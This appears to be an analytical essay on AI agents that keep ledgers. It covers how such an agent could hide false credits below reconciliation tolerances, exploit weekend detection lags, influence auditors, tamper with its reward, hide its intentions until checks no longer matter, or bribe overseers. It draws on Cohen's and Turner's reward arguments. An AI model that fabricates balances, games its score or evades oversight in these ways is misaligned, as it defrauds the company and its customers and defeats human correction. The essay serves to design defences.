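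The vendor or a regulator could look for such a total by adding up the companies' daily differences. Suppose the genuine differences at each company average zero, have a standard deviation of $300,000, and are independent of those at other companies. The standard deviation of the sum across *N* companies grows in proportion to √*N*, while the total of equal false credits grows in proportion to *N*. For 1,000 companies, three standard deviations of the sum are about $28 million. False credits of about $28,000 at each company would reach that level, although no company could distinguish that amount from its own noise.

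Genuine differences are not completely independent, because a public holiday, for example, delays payments everywhere. If the differences at any two companies had a correlation of 0.01, three standard deviations would rise to about $94 million. The regulator could remove much of this shared noise by comparing companies that use the agent with similar companies that don't. Companies would have to report their differences, including any they had cleared, but not their customers' data. The regulator would also need to know which ledgers each agent can write to, because if one agent keeps the books of two banks, neither bank's ledger is an independent record for the other.

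A separate problem is that the tolerance grows with the institution. The payments company's tolerance is 0.01% of what it owes, so if that amount grew a hundredfold, to $1 trillion, the tolerance would be $100 million.

A tolerance that grows in proportion to the company is also looser than it needs to be. If the company grew a hundredfold by adding customers whose payments were independent and similar in size, the spread of genuine differences would grow only tenfold. A tolerance of $10 million would then produce no more false alarms than $1 million did before.

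Even $10 million may be too much to leave to one agent. A fixed cap of $5 million on all the accounts the agent can write to does not grow with the company. Staff can also match every credit in those accounts to an incoming payment and allow no discrepancy once the payment is due. The effort this takes depends on how much work the company gives the agent, not on the size of the whole ledger. If the accounts outgrow the cap, the company should raise it only by the amount of deposits it has confirmed.

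### Interfering with the checker

So far the agent has left the checks alone, but a more capable agent might interfere with them instead of keeping its false credits small. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. They find that the agent can never tell whether its goal is what the reward stands for or the sending of the reward itself, because no observation can rule out the second. This gives the agent a reason to intervene in how it receives its reward.

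Cohen illustrates the argument in the interview with a box that displays how good the world is as a number between zero and one. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit two explanations, either that the reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera sees. If the agent put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, its reward would match the number on the paper. The agent would then adopt the second explanation and try to control what the camera sees and prevent anyone from interfering.

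The same ambiguity could arise in a ledger if the operator switched from scoring the raw balance to scoring a figure confirmed by auditors. As long as that figure was accurate, "money received" and "whatever the auditors report" would both explain the agent's scores. An agent that settled on the second explanation would gain from influencing the auditors' report, even if false credits alone no longer earned it anything.

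Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and must plan rationally when it is uncertain. It must not start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended, and it must be able to test the alternatives without losing much. It must be possible to intervene in how the reward is provided, and the agent must be able to defeat the people who try to prevent it from doing so.

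These assumptions don't hold for every agent. Cohen expects the third to fail for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than an explanation that involves the computer running the game. A bookkeeping agent that can only post entries is more like the chess program than an agent that also reads staff email and administers servers is. A company can therefore make the assumptions less likely to hold by giving the agent fewer permissions.

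Cohen also doubts that the argument applies to agents that are too weak to take control, since people would shut them down for anything that looked bad. But he is describing an agent that must secure its reward against the whole world for a very long time, and interfering with one company's reconciliation can be much easier. Iguchi managed it at Daiwa because the bank had put him in charge of the staff who should have checked his trades. The need for concealment is therefore most likely to limit an agent that understands the consequences of discovery but has neither the permissions nor the ability to disable the checks.

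A clean ledger would be poor evidence that a very capable agent won't fabricate balances later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that an agent that expects far more reward after taking control may not pursue reward before then, except to avoid suspicion. Such an agent could fabricate nothing until the checks no longer mattered.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputes the premise that trained agents pursue reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it but does not necessarily make the agent want reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward an AI for putting rubbish in a bin. The AI may learn what the button does and still have no reason to seize it, because training has reinforced only its behaviour towards rubbish. Turner later limited this argument to training methods that adjust behaviour directly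 without learning a model of the world, and he does not rule out agents that care strongly about reward.

Cohen replies in the interview that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat the score as evidence of what it should do, so it cannot play them all well without trying to raise the score. He thinks part of the dispute is about wording. When others say an agent just wants to win at chess, he would say it believes that reward comes from winning.

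*Absolutist AI* (2023) notes that researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning will produce agents that maximise expected value. The paper is not a response to Cohen and colleagues, but this disagreement raises a broader doubt about their argument, which relies on rational planning.

These criticisms make interference less certain, but they also weaken the case for relying on concealment, because staying at $1 million to protect a future score also takes rational planning. If Turner is right, the agent's behaviour depends more on which entries earned reward during training. An agent that was rewarded for false credits before anyone found them might keep writing credits of that size out of habit, even after the company lowered its tolerance. Che and Wu's MoneyWorld experiments show that training can produce models that follow a displayed payoff, so a company that trains an agent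 on a visible balance shouldn't count on Turner's more reassuring possibility.

Using a second AI agent as the checker may not solve the problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes rewarding such an agent for finding situations that the first agent's system scores highly but people rate poorly. Cohen thinks that setting advanced agents against each other would be unstable because one would eventually gain an advantage. He also argues that a very advanced agent could offer its overseers maximum reward in exchange for their silence. A simple program that subtracts the bank's total from the ledger's total can't be bribed this way because it has no reward, but staff still have to protect its inputs.

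### A procedure for assessing a ledger

An assessor can combine these points with the earlier calculations in five steps. The example agent can write to 40 accounts at the payments company, which together hold $400,000 of real money. It will run for one year, and its score is the sum of each day's recorded balance. The company caps each account at $5 million, reconciles every business day and carries differences forward.

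1. Identify the objective. The assessor needs to know what the operator's software counts, when the score becomes final, and what the agent loses on discovery. In this example it loses access to the ledger, so it has a reason to hide. If the score were the highest balance ever reached, hiding would be worth nothing to the agent, and the assessor could go straight to the last step.
2. Find an independent record. The outside banks send their statements directly to the company's staff, and the agent cannot edit them. If there were no such record, as with Madoff's customers, the assessor could not calculate a hidden maximum.
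3. Compute the hidden maximum. The account caps leave room for $199.6 million, but only $1 million can pass reconciliation, so the maximum is $1 million. If the agent works in several ledgers, the assessor adds up the maximum for each.
4. Compute the break-even large balance. This is the hidden maximum multiplied by the days remaining and divided by the detection lag. At the start of the year, with a lag of one day, it is $365 million.
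5. See which rule blocks that balance. The account caps stop the agent at $199.6 million, so on an ordinary weekday it does better by hiding $1 million.

The answer changes over weekends and holidays. If the agent writes a credit just after Friday's check, staff won't find it until Monday, so the lag is three days and the break-even falls to $122 million. Over a five-day Easter closure, it falls to $73 million. The caps allow both amounts, so the agent would do better by writing the large balance. An assessor who used only the weekday lag would wrongly conclude that the caps were strict enough.

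An aggregate cap of $5 million would leave room for only $4.6 million in false credits, well below any of these break-even amounts. But the break-even amount shrinks as the run nears its end. If a five-day closure came with fewer than 23 days left, $4.6 million in false credits would exceed it. The assessor should therefore repeat the last two steps for the final weeks and for every long closure.

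### Changing the limits and the score

The stealth limit's most serious weakness is that it doesn't restrain an agent indifferent to discovery. An aggregate cap addresses this by limiting how large a false balance can become, even for a few minutes, but it doesn't limit how long a smaller one can last. It also allows false credits up to the cap in every ledger, and it fails if the agent can raise the cap or write to accounts outside it.

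Automatic halts shorten the life of a large balance. If the payments company adopted South Korea's five-minute interval and kept the halt active at weekends, the break-even in the example would rise to about $105 billion. But a halt doesn't help against totals below its trigger or an agent that counts its highest balance. False alarms also block genuine customers, which may tempt the company to raise the trigger. The operator should not read the agent's score during a halt, because the false balance may still be in the frozen ledger.

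If an agent's score depends on its balance at a known time, such as the end of a quarter, switching to unannounced measurement dates helps. Suppose the operator instead adds up the balances on 12 days chosen at random from the year. An agent that inflates its balance for one day then has only a 3.3% chance of gaining from it. But an agent that maximises its expected score can make up for the low chance by fabricating a larger amount. Concealing a fabricated $1 million all year would add $12 million to its score, and a fabricated balance of $365 million held for one day would add the same on average. Random dates therefore make the agent behave as if every day counted, and the company still needs a cap. They also fail if the agent can tell when a measurement is about to happen.

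The other two changes concern what the agent gains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recommends a better objective as the remedy for gaming a reward. For tampering with the reward's measurement, which AI researchers also call wireheading, it recommends a system in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

In a ledger, the operator could score only credits that match payments in the outside banks' records. If *A* is the money received and *F* the false credits, the recorded balance is *A* + *F*, but the score is *A*. The agent then gains nothing from *F*, whether or not anyone discovers it. This goes further than a limit because it removes the reason to fabricate. The agent could still raise its score by borrowing money and leaving it in the account, so the operator should also subtract debts.

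The change may come too late for an agent already trained on the raw balance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a trained agent keeps pursuing the rewards its training led it to expect, even if they never arrive once it is deployed, so developers would have to use confirmed assets during training as well. Everitt and colleagues also warn that isolating or encrypting a reward function may not work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They would rather change what the agent is motivated to do. Keeping the bank's records out of reach is still a sensible precaution for an agent that can't yet get around well-tested permissions.

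Cohen and two colleagues tried to remove the motive for interference by limiting how far ahead an agent looks. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes an agent that works with its operator inside a closed room and seeks only reward in the current episode. Power outside the room can't increase that reward, so the agent has no reason to seek it. One remaining problem the paper names is that the agent has to learn how the world works and may start with false beliefs. Another is that it may suspect its reward is the number the computer stores rather than the one the operator gives, and wonder whether it could trick the operator into changing that number after leaving the room.

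With a ledger, short episodes also weaken the agent's reason to avoid later discovery, so the operator would have to confirm the assets before settling each episode's score.

A ceiling on the objective limits how large a false balance the agent has reason to create. If the score stops rising at $2 million, an agent with $10,000 of genuine money gains nothing by fabricating more than $1.99 million, even if it doesn't mind being caught. It may still fabricate that amount. If the ceiling is low enough for the fabricated amount to pass reconciliation, the agent can reach its maximum score without being caught.

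Experiments suggest that a ceiling alone does not keep an agent on its task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents with a reward modelled on bodily needs, which adds nothing once those needs are satisfied. The total reward from this signal had a provable cap, but agents trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method still exploited it in both tasks. They ended their episodes with their needs satisfied and the task unsolved, even though solving it would have earned more at every setting the researchers checked. A signal that the agents could refill themselves was worse than no signal.

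In the experiments, a modest penalty for resetting the signal returned the agent to its task. The closest equivalent in a ledger might be to deduct points for every credit the agent enters by hand, while genuine payments post automatically. The experiments did not involve accounts, so a company would have to test how large the deduction needs to be.

A ceiling also does not remove the motive to interfere. The reward in Cohen's box example cannot exceed one, but he expects a sufficiently advanced agent to keep working to make that maximum more secure. Similarly, an agent that had reached a $2 million ceiling could still gain by reducing the chance that someone corrects the balance.
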